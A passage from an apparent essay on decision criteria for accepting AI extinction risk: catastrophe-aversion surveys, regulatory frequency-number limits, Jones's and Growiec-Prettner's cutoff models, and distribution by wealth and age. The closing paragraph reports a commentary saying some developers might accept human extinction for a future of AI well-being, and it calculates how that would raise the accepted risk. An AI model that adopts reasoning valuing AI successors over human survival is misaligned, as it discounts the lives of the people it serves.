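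| 22 senior French officials (1991) | How unlikely must an accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths be to match a 10% chance of ten deaths? | Strong catastrophe aversion |
| 222 people, on the London Underground (1995) | Are 25–30 deaths in one accident worse than the same number in separate accidents? | 20% said yes, and 67% thought separate accidents were worse |
| Swedish public, on traffic (2012) | Prevent frequent accidents with one death, or rare large ones? | Most preferred to prevent the single deaths |
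| Swedish administrators, on traffic (2012) | The same | About 40% each way, and 20% had no preference |

The students chose to prevent single deaths even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. A catastrophe-neutral French official would have answered 1% for 100 deaths and 0.1% for 1,000. The officials gave lower figures, which indicates catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich advise caution about this result because the officials were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind.

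The type of danger also seems to matter. A Japanese team led by Kenshi Itaoka found catastrophe aversion when people considered nuclear accidents that could kill thousands. Rheinberger found the opposite for road accidents. His estimates imply that the badness of an accident rises with the number of deaths to the power of 0.84, so ten deaths in one accident are only 6.9 times as bad as one death. In the ten-person example, a planner with this attitude would consider option A as bad as a 14.5% chance that everyone dies, while a utilitarian would consider it as bad as a 10% chance.

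### Why people may accept catastrophes

One explanation is that people find it hard to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths, which psychologists call *psychophysical numbing*. An accident that kills 1,000 people may be nowhere near ten times as upsetting as one that kills 100. If this explains the results, they reflect a limit of our emotions that a planner has little reason to copy.

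Another explanation is that people don't want to guarantee that someone dies, so they prefer a gamble in which everybody might live. Experiments with real money give this explanation some support, since people paid more to insure against separate losses than against losses that everyone would suffer together. This attitude is close to Fleurbaey's criterion and would favour option C however large the group.

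Respondents in Rheinberger's study gave a third reason. They thought a planner should be held responsible for a series of small accidents but saw rare large ones as random events. That is a judgment about blame, and it would not apply if the planner had knowingly accepted the risk of a large accident.

People also tend to exaggerate small probabilities when they gamble, which should make them more afraid of rare catastrophes. But most surveys find catastrophe acceptance, so Rheinberger and Treich suspect that other influences are stronger.

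Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, who ran the student survey, concluded that no formula based only on the number of deaths could measure an accident's effect on society. They argued that accidents are also signals of future trouble. A train crash with many victims may change little if everyone understands how it happened, but a small accident at a nuclear plant can have enormous effects if it convinces people that worse ones are likely. This could explain why people fear nuclear accidents more than road accidents, even if they don't care how many people die together. It can't explain why extinction would be especially bad, because nobody would be left to heed the warning.

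### Surveys about extinction

Most of the studies in Rheinberger and Treich's list concern fewer than 1,000 deaths. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's comparison instead. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% rather than Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. People who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

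Some participants saw a version in which the victims were zebras, and others saw one in which the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and a fourth described that future as extremely good. The table shows how many participants agreed with Parfit that the second difference was greater.

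| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People committed to preventing such disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Extremely good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and his colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. The researchers don't think the answers to the basic question necessarily reflect people's considered views. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit.

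The basic question didn't say whether the population would recover, though, and Parfit's ranking depends on that. The fourth version said that humanity would return to its original size, so its higher figures may be partly due to that assurance and not only to the quality of the future.

The experiment also does not measure catastrophe aversion. A planner who squares the number of deaths would judge the first difference greater, as with Parfit's wars. The second difference becomes greater only if the planner raises the number of deaths to a power above about 3.1.

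Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 American and 143 Chinese participants how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, while the median estimates of the actual risk this century were 5% and 15%. In a separate American sample, people ranked extinction sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

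Coleman and colleagues then asked half of another 1,000 Americans to first consider a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median required probability for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Someone who judged only by expected deaths, and who thought both risks equally easy to reduce, would require a probability about 8,000 times lower for extinction than for the city, because extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people. Even if they answered 100% for the city, they would answer about 0.01% for extinction.

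The comparison with the city didn't change how participants divided resources between preventing extinction and other issues. Coleman and colleagues also gave part of a different sample 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected-value reasoning, and that didn't change the division either. They suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, or that people care more about relieving present suffering. The data come from 2022 to 2024, so opinion about the risk may have changed since.

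Neither study asked people to choose between a certain loss and a small chance of losing everyone, as in the choice between options A and C. The result closest in scale on Rheinberger and Treich's list comes from a ranking question by Sunstein with up to 200 million deaths, and the answers again showed catastrophe acceptance. If numbing explains the accident survey results, it should be stronger at that scale. But fear of losing society itself can hardly affect answers about 30 deaths on the Underground, so those answers are weak evidence about what people would accept to prevent extinction.

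### Frequency–number curves

Safety regulators often limit how frequent accidents of each size may be, using a *frequency–number curve*, or F–N curve. For every number of deaths N, the curve shows how often an activity causes accidents with at least N deaths. The regulator draws a limit on the same graph, and the activity passes if its curve never rises above it. The limit usually has the form

F(N) = k / Nᵃ

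where k sets how strict the limit is overall and a sets how quickly it tightens as accidents get larger. Both axes of the graph are logarithmic, so the limit is a straight line with a slope of −a. With a slope of −1, an accident ten times larger must be ten times rarer. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times rarer. Rheinberger and Treich call a regulator catastrophe averse if the slope is steeper than −1.

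In the ten-person example, let the limit allow one certain death, so that k is 1.

| Chance of at least | Option A | Option B | Option C | Limit, slope −1 | Limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 100% | 65.1% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 deaths | 0% | 26.4% | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 deaths | 0% | 7.0% | 10% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 10 deaths | 0% | almost 0% | 10% | 10% | 1% |

All three options pass with a slope of −1, and A and C reach the limit exactly. With a slope of −2, A still passes, B narrowly fails because two deaths are slightly too likely, and C fails by a factor of ten. To pass, C's chance of killing everyone would have to fall to 1%, which is also the equivalent extinction risk for the planner who squares the number of deaths.

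A slope of −1 is neutral only when each risk being compared has a single possible accident size. Suppose a fourth risk follows that limit exactly, with a 100% chance of at least one death, 50% of at least two, 33.3% of at least three, and so on down to 10% for all ten. It passes just as options A and C do, but its expected deaths are 2.9 instead of 1. The test depends only on the point where a curve comes closest to the limit or exceeds it most. Rheinberger and Treich object that such criteria lack a good theoretical basis.

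The Netherlands adopted a slope of −2 in the 1980s for sites that handle dangerous substances, meaning that an accident with n times as many deaths should be n² times less likely. The guide figures were one in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths and one in ten million a year for 100 or more. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive treats the risk of an accident with 50 or more deaths at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is higher than one in 5,000 a year. Analysts there usually draw a line through that point with a slope of −1, which adds no extra weight for size. Hong Kong also uses −1 but rules out any accident with more than 1,000 deaths, however rare, which adds a separate aversion to disasters above that size.

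Some analysts instead add a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected number of deaths. With a multiple of 2, options A, B and C score 1, 2.9 and 7.

### Limits for advanced AI

Extending these curves to the death of everyone alive gives extremely strict limits. From the Dutch starting point of one in 100,000 a year for ten deaths, a slope of −1 would limit the risk of eight billion deaths to one in 80 trillion a year, and a slope of −2 would limit it to one in 64 sextillion (64 followed by 21 zeros). Nobody could show that a new technology meets either limit.

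Regulators designed the curves for industrial sites, and the limits don't count deaths that a technology might prevent. But they do cover societal risk, which limits on individual risk leave out. *Individual risk* is one person's yearly probability of dying from a danger, and *societal risk* concerns events that kill many people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces this distinction to the engineer Chauncey Starr and argues that society has not agreed on how much risk from AI to tolerate. A yearly extinction risk of one in a million adds only one in a million to each person's yearly risk of dying, which most people would ignore, but it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year.

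According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI companies usually set thresholds by naming a capability that triggers extra safeguards, instead of limiting how likely and how severe a harm may be. One company's threshold, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, is reached when an AI would let a non-expert reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This specifies when the company must act, but not what probability of a given number of deaths it will accept. The evaluation recommends that the company state a maximum probability and severity for each kind of risk.

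Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* contrasts this with industries where governments set the acceptable level of risk. American nuclear operators must show that the risk of reactor failure is below one in 10,000 per reactor each year, and the risk of a large radioactive release below one in a million. Neither limit is defined in terms of deaths, so they don't imply a particular slope.

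*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that AI risk tolerance should eventually be a number, probability multiplied by severity. If severity is the number of deaths, this rule is catastrophe-neutral. It treats options A and C as equally bad, which amounts to a slope of −1 for accidents of one fixed size. Until exact figures are possible, the framework would combine numerical probabilities with descriptions of harmful scenarios.

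In *Risk Tiers* (2025), Caputo, Campos and colleagues propose sorting AI systems by the likelihood and severity of harm. In their illustration, an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, but chances of 95% and 5% might not be. Setting those limits requires deciding how much worse the serious harm is. They admit that the severity of losing control of an AI is especially hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. They also note that society accepts the combined risk from all AI companies. If ten companies each had an independent one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing extinction, the total yearly chance would be about one in 100,000.

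Caputo and colleagues suggest surveys of affected people as one starting point for choosing the limits. If regulators used Rheinberger's estimate for road accidents, an accident ten times larger would have to be only 6.9 times rarer, compared with ten times rarer under a neutral rule. The limit on extinction would therefore be looser, although Rheinberger's respondents were thinking about accidents that killed a few people a year.

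### Should a planner follow these attitudes?

Some survey answers can't guide a planner because they depend on how the question is worded. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the programmes were described by lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. When they were described by deaths, 78% chose the gamble. In a later study that stated both lives saved and deaths, 43% chose the certain result. The outcomes were identical under both of Tversky and Kahneman's wordings, so no criterion based on outcomes can be consistent with both majority choices.

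Lichtenstein and others have argued that, whatever the public thinks, officials have a moral duty to save as many lives as possible, so it shouldn't matter whether deaths happen together. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, replies that economists can't take this for granted, because cost–benefit analysis treats each person as the best judge of their own welfare. If people care about how they might die as well as their chance of dying, that should affect what they would pay for safety.

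Linnerooth-Buyer separates a dislike of large death tolls from a dislike of *collective fates*, in which one event decides what happens to everyone and individuals have little control. She compares 1,000 people who each face a separate one-in-1,000 risk of death with a one-in-1,000 chance that all of them die. People might prefer the separate risks simply because no single event would decide everyone's fate. She finds this preference easier to defend than a dislike of large death tolls, which seems to imply that a life matters more if many others are lost with it.

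Her argument is strongest for what people want for themselves, but most of the surveys asked respondents to choose for strangers. A respondent's dislike of collective fates is no evidence that the strangers share it. The surveys also posed hypothetical choices and typically told people to ignore costs.

Surveys could still measure how strongly people wish for somebody to survive, which a planner needs to know. The equivalent extinction risk of 6.7% assumed that each of the ten people valued this half as much as their own survival, and a well-designed survey could show whether that is realistic. Parfit and Frick believe extinction would be bad even if nobody had such a wish, and a survey couldn't show whether they are right.

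## How much does the choice of criterion change the verdict on AI?

Economists have already applied one of these criteria to AI. The planner in Jones's model is utilitarian and must choose between using a powerful AI and doing without it. The AI would make people richer and might help them live longer, but there is a one-time chance, δ, that it kills everyone as soon as it is switched on. The planner uses the AI if

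(1 − δ) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI

The *extinction-risk cutoff* is the highest value of δ that the planner accepts, which is

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

The formula cannot reflect any view about whether it matters that people die together. The other criteria need a different formula, and some give quite different cutoffs.

### How Jones gets his cutoffs

The planner has to compare being richer with being alive. Jones starts from the usual American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. He then chooses a number γ, called risk aversion, that sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 2, a person's well-being in one year is

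u(c) = 7 − 1/c

where c is their consumption as a multiple of today's American average. The average American has a well-being of 6, and nobody can ever have more than 7. Infinite consumption would therefore improve an average American's life by only a sixth.

Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, and gives well-being 1% less weight for each year of delay, after allowing for births. Total future well-being is then 325 for each person alive today. If AI raises growth to 10%, the total is 341.7, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the total is 458 and the cutoff is 29.0%.

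| What AI does | Cutoff if γ is 2 | Cutoff if γ is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Raises growth from 2% to 10% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Gives everyone infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Halves the death rate, with growth still at 2% | 25.8% | 25.4% |
| Halves the death rate and raises growth to 10% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

The third row isn't in Jones's paper, but it follows from his formula. It shows that nearly all of the tolerance for extinction risk comes from longer lives, because the limit on well-being applies to gains from consumption but not to extra years of life.

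If γ is 1 or less, the limit disappears and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing. In 2024 he told Stanford GSB Insights that none of his results are predictions or recommendations. The journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), likewise examines the conditions under which we should continue or stop.

### Where shared and separate deaths become the same

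Suppose the AI is certain to kill a randomly chosen fraction δ of people, instead of having a probability δ of killing everyone. In Jones's model, every later generation is then smaller by the same fraction, so total welfare with AI is multiplied by 1 − δ, just as it is under the extinction risk. A planner who accepts a 29% chance of extinction would also accept the certain death of 29% of people, or 2.3 billion out of eight billion. These two outcomes are options C and A on a larger scale.

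The same thing happens if the danger continues from year to year. With an extinction risk of δ a year and an ordinary death rate of m, a person's chance of surviving T years is

exp[−(δ + m) × T]

Jones points out that only the sum of the ordinary death rate and the yearly extinction risk matters. If AI cut ordinary deaths from 1% to 0.5% a year and added a yearly extinction risk of 0.5%, each person's chance of surviving would be the same as before. The planner would then count any extra consumption as a net gain.

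At the end of the 2023 working paper, Jones acknowledges that "many people have the instinct that these two risks should not be symmetric", and says that this could lead to more conservative cutoffs. That could be true for a planner who is averse to catastrophes, but a planner who follows Fleurbaey's criterion also treats the two risks differently and considers the separate deaths worse.

Jones's planner counts future generations, but the two risks remain equal because the population in his model never recovers. Alexandrie and Eden's doubts about recovery therefore support treating the two risks as equal, although Jones doesn't discuss recovery.

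The value of longer lives also depends on the assumption about births. If the death rate halves and the birth rate doesn't change, the population grows half a percentage point faster every year, and the planner counts all the additional people. If births fell by as much as deaths, people would live twice as long but half as many would be born, so the population would follow the same path as without AI. The cutoff would then drop from 29.0% back to 4.9%, because the planner counts only how many people are alive in each year and how well off they are.

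This problem doesn't arise for a planner who cares only about people alive now. Such a planner could ignore births and give later well-being 1% less weight each year. The calculation is then identical to Jones's, and 29.0% is the risk that each living person would accept for their own sake. For a planner who also counts future people, the figure depends on how many children long-lived people have.

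### Doubling everyone's lifespan

Jones has a simpler example in which the criterion is easier to change. The same number of people are born each year, they all live equally long, and their well-being is constant. If AI doubles their lifespan, it doubles the number of people alive and so doubles total welfare. A utilitarian planner who doesn't discount the future accepts up to a 50% risk of extinction, because a 50% chance of twice the welfare has the same expected value as today's welfare for certain.

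A catastrophe-averse planner who applies the exponential formula to the total scores each outcome as 1 − exp(−k × total welfare), where k sets how averse the planner is. Let x be k multiplied by total welfare without AI. Doing without AI scores 1 − exp(−x), and successful AI scores 1 − exp(−2x). Extinction scores 0, so the cutoff is

δ* = 1 − [1 − exp(−x)] / [1 − exp(−2x)] = 1 / [1 + exp(x)]

| x | Cutoff if AI doubles welfare | Highest cutoff, however much AI helps |
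|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 61% |
| 1 | 27% | 37% |
| 2 | 12% | 14% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The ten people in options A, B and C correspond to x = 2, because each survivor added 0.2 to the exponent. The cutoff for them under this criterion is a 12% risk. With 20 people, each still adding 0.2, x would be 4 and the cutoff would fall to 1.8%, so it matters here too whether k shrinks as the population grows.

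The exponential formula also differs from the utilitarian planner in the last column of the table. No outcome can score more than 1, so even an infinitely good future can't justify an extinction risk above exp(−x). Jones's limit on the value of consumption works the same way for each person, but unlike the exponential formula, it doesn't limit the value of longer lives or larger populations.

The choice of criterion affects a result that Jones calls surprising. With γ at 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only infinite consumption, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI also halves the death rate. In the second case, the population grows half a percentage point faster each year with AI, so after 1,000 years it is about 150 times larger than it would be without AI. A planner who barely discounts the future will accept an enormous risk to have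 so many more people. With the exponential formula and x = 1, the cutoff in the same case is about 37%, close to the highest that formula allows.

In Jones's main case, with 10% growth, a halved death rate and γ at 2, the same formula lowers the cutoff from 29.0% to 16% if x is 1 and to 8% if x is 2. When AI brings only faster growth, the cutoff falls from 4.9% to 2.8% if x is 1 and to 1.5% if x is 2. Catastrophe aversion of this strength therefore makes the planner roughly two to four times as strict.

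### Longer lives for everyone, or for some

Fleurbaey's criterion gives a different answer because it depends on how AI's benefits are distributed. Suppose that without AI half of people live 40 years and half live 120, an average of 80. If we average the square roots of these lifespans, this is as good as everyone living 74.6 years. In each row of the table, AI doubles the average to 160 years, and extinction leaves everyone with nothing, as in Jones's example.

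| Lifespans with AI | Utilitarian cutoff | Fleurbaey's criterion, square root |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives 160 years | 50% | 53% |
| Half live 80 years, half live 240 | 50% | 50% |
| Half live 40 years, half live 280 | 50% | 44% |

The planner accepts more risk than a utilitarian only if AI makes lifespans more equal. If AI doubles every lifespan, lifespans stay unequal in the same proportion and the cutoff is 50%. If only the people who already live longest benefit, the planner accepts less risk than a utilitarian. Inequality aversion is a reason to develop a risky AI only if we expect the poor and the sick to share in its benefits.

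The effect is fairly small in all three rows because everybody has a reasonably long life whether or not the planner uses AI. In the ten-person example, where one person died and nine lived on, the same criterion raised the equivalent extinction risk from 10% to 19%. The cutoff would be higher if the alternative to AI were many deaths in childhood. It would reach 75% in the first row for a planner who considered only the worst-off person.

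Fleurbaey's criterion also doesn't depend on how many people are born, because it averages over people instead of adding them up. If births halved as lifespans doubled, the figures in the last column would stay the same, but the utilitarian cutoff would fall from 50% to zero. Whether one long life is better than two lives half as long therefore affects the verdict more than inequality aversion does.

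### How much to spend on making AI safer

If AI is coming anyway, a planner must decide how much to spend on making it less dangerous. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, approaches this using the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than US output per person of about $85,000 a year.

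The amount worth spending also depends on how much risk the money would remove. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction, which would happen after ten years. It also assumes that half of this risk can be removed, and that spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, it is best to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share to spend averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the simulations it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or the money would have done little good. Jones leaves future generations out of all these figures.

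The price of $10 million comes from small risks that people face separately, but Jones applies it to a danger that everyone faces together. He models extinction the same way as the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of output in response to a death rate of about 0.3%. The pandemic resembled option B, since some people died while most survived.

A catastrophe-averse planner would find the price right for separate risks but too low for shared ones. In the ten-person example with 0.2 per survivor, this planner considers extinction nearly three times as bad as it would be if only expected deaths counted. We can estimate the effect on spending from a case in Jones's paper. When he triples the value of what extinction would destroy, to include one future generation, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of output. A planner who tripled the value because the deaths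 would come together would also spend 29.5%.

Fleurbaey's planner would agree with Jones's 15.8% if people were equally well off to begin with, because everyone would then share the same fate. This planner would instead raise the price of separate deaths above $10 million. The two planners who reject Jones's equal treatment of separate and simultaneous deaths therefore disagree about which of his prices is wrong.

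The economist and politician Andrew Leigh discussed Jones's calculations in a May 2026 lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction*. He argues that extinction is different in kind from a war or a depression because humanity cannot recover from it. In his formula, a survival term equals 1 in every year that humanity exists and 0 in every year after extinction, so extinction removes all later well-being. He compares a risky AI to a bridge that halves travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing under everyone on it.

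Leigh's argument, like Parfit's, is about the lost future and doesn't require catastrophe aversion. If nobody were born after the present generation, a 10% chance of extinction would again be exactly as bad under his formula as losing 10% of lives for certain. Leigh thinks future lives count, but he points out that Jones's figures are large without them.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

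Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter conclusion than Jones, although their planner has no special aversion to shared deaths either. ("P(doom)" is a common shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction.) They compare a world without transformative AI, in which consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one in which AI takes over economic decisions. Growth then rises to 30% if the AI's goals match ours, but everyone dies immediately if they don't. With risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts an extinction risk of at most 0.28%. This limit rises to 45% with risk aversion of 1 and falls to about one in 90,000 with risk aversion of 2.

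Most of the gap between these figures and Jones's comes from how the two models value being alive. Growiec and Prettner set well-being at zero when a person's consumption falls to a subsistence minimum, rather than using estimates of the value of life. Their results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. For an average American, that would mean life is worth living on anything above about a dollar a year. Jones's formula with γ at 2 puts that threshold at about a seventh of average consumption, or $5,700.

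If life is that good at a dollar a year, an average American already has nearly all the well-being that money can buy and has little to gain from AI. With risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Replacing 430 with Jones's six, while keeping Growiec and Prettner's growth rates, discount rate and risk aversion, raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. The assumed value of life changes the cutoff by a factor of more than 50, far more than the exponential formula did in Jones's main case.

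Growiec and Prettner consider whether humanity should fear extinction more than individuals fear death, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. They gave the same reason in *The Paradox of Doom*. They suggest that any extra weight on extinction would add to the discount rate, and that testing several rates therefore covers this possibility.

Raising the discount rate doesn't capture aversion to immediate extinction, because it makes the planner care less about the future that extinction would destroy. With risk aversion of 1.5 and 30% growth, raising the rate from 0.2% to 3% increases the accepted risk from 0.08% to 0.28%, so a planner meant to be more averse to extinction would accept more than three times the risk. To represent catastrophe aversion, the model would have to change how the planner scores extinction compared with separate deaths, as the exponential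 formula does.

Their planner would also give up as much as 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction, even with risk aversion of 1. This is less extreme than it sounds because income is growing rapidly. At 30% growth, the remaining eighth would match today's total consumption in about seven years. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe. Most of Jones's simulations lead to the same conclusion with a lower value of life, so it is more secure than the 0.28% limit.

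### Rich and poor

All of these models give one answer for everybody, but people differ in how much they could gain from AI and how much they could lose. Jones notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble because extra consumption is worth more to them. We can use his formulas to calculate how much more willing they should be. In the table, we assume that γ is 2 and that AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate.

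| Person's consumption today | Cutoff if AI brings 10% growth | Cutoff if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half the American average | 10% | 33% |
| American average | 4.9% | 29% |
| Twice the average | 2.4% | 27% |
| Four times the average | 1.2% | 26% |

If AI only makes people richer, someone with half the average income would accept eight times the risk that someone with four times the average would. If AI also lengthens lives, the two would accept nearly the same risk, because rich people gain little from more money but as much as anyone from living longer.

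The same difference appears in Jones's simpler model, in which people can stop using the AI at any time. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and adds a 1% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%. Someone 57% richer than the average American would want to stop immediately, while someone poorer than average would want to continue longer. But they all share one world, so they can't each choose when to stop.

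The assumption that everyone's income grows at the same rate is doubtful. Suppose that AI doubles the well-being of nine of our ten people but does nothing for Ann. A utilitarian planner accepts up to a 47% risk that all ten die. Fleurbaey's criterion and the ex ante egalitarian one, both with the square root, also give 47%. The exponential formula with 0.2 per person gives 12%. Ann would refuse any risk because she gains nothing, yet all four criteria accept some, even though two of them are averse to inequality.

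The nine winners could change the tenth person's mind by sharing their gains. If all ten ended up with 1.9 times their present well-being, everyone would accept a risk of up to 47%. Promising to share the benefits would therefore do more to win people's agreement than any choice among the four criteria.

### Old and young

Age matters most when AI promises longer lives. Suppose that people die at 80 without AI and at 160 with it, and that each year is equally good. A person aged a has 80 − a years left without AI and 160 − a with it, so the highest risk they would accept for themselves is

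80 / (160 − a)

This comes to 50% for a newborn, 57% at age 20 and 80% at age 60. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition fits the 60-year-old best, because they are closest to death.

Old and young people would disagree even more about when to develop AI. Suppose five of our ten people are 20 and five are 60. If they develop AI now, there is a 30% risk that it kills all ten. If they wait 20 years, safety research will cut the risk to 10%, but the five older people will have died at 80. The numbers are invented and don't come from Bostrom.

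| | Develop AI now | Wait 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected further years for a 20-year-old | 98 | 128 |
| Expected further years for a 60-year-old | 70 | 20 |
| Total expected further years (utilitarian) | 840 | 740 |
| Fleurbaey's criterion, square root, whole lives | 123 | 111 |
| Exponential formula, with x = 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The criteria now lead to different choices. The utilitarian planner develops AI now, because the older people would lose more years from waiting than the younger ones would gain. Fleurbaey's planner does the same, by a slightly wider margin, because waiting would leave half the group living 80 years while the others probably reached 160. The catastrophe-averse planner waits, accepting five certain deaths to reduce the risk that all ten die, and would still wait if x were as low as 0.3.

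The example has the same structure as the choice between options A and C, except that old people die instead of the lottery's victim. But it is less evenly balanced, because the older people have already lived 60 years and know they are the ones who will die. In a group of seven young people and three old ones, waiting would be better even on the utilitarian criterion, by 956 expected years to 896. A planner who gave much weight to people not yet born would also favour waiting, because it raises humanity's chance of survival from 70% to 90%.

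Young people would also lose more from extinction. In his 2025 paper, Jones values a newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. Spending on safety is therefore worth more to the young, although older people tend to be richer and may be better able to pay for it.

### People who have not agreed

If the treatment for our ten ill people worked separately for each of them, each could accept or refuse it, as surgical patients do. But a decision to risk extinction applies to everyone. If everyone had to agree, the limit would be the highest risk that the most reluctant person would accept. That is 57% for the 20-year-olds in the ageing example, 1.2% for the richest person when AI brings only growth, and zero for Ann.

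The ex ante Pareto principle doesn't help when people disagree about developing a risky AI, because it applies only when they agree. Adding up well-being settles the matter, but only by letting large gains for some people outweigh the refusal of others. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's principle, that a leader shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent, would forbid developing the AI while anyone objects. But people who would die without its medical benefits could complain that the objectors were deciding their fate too. Unlike the climbers in Pettigrew's example, who can turn back, these people have no safe option.

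Growiec and Prettner point out that, in practice, a few political leaders and company executives will probably decide. They think such people show unusually little fear of existential risk and may also feel that competition forces them to gamble. In their model, replacing a planner whose risk aversion is 1.5 with one whose risk aversion is 1 raises the accepted risk from 0.28% to 45%. With Jones's value of life, the increase is smaller but still large, from about 16% to about 59%.

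The decision-makers may also use a different criterion from the public. A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), claims that many people who develop AI are utilitarians or lean that way, that their views are far from representative, and that some might risk human extinction for a future full of blissful AIs. If a planner counts the well-being of AIs, human extinction no longer has to score zero. In Jones's lifespan example, if the AIs that replaced us had a quarter of humanity's current total well-being, the highest extinction risk a utilitarian planner would accept in return for doubled lifespans would rise from 50% to 57%. If they had as much as humanity has now, the planner would accept even certain extinction.
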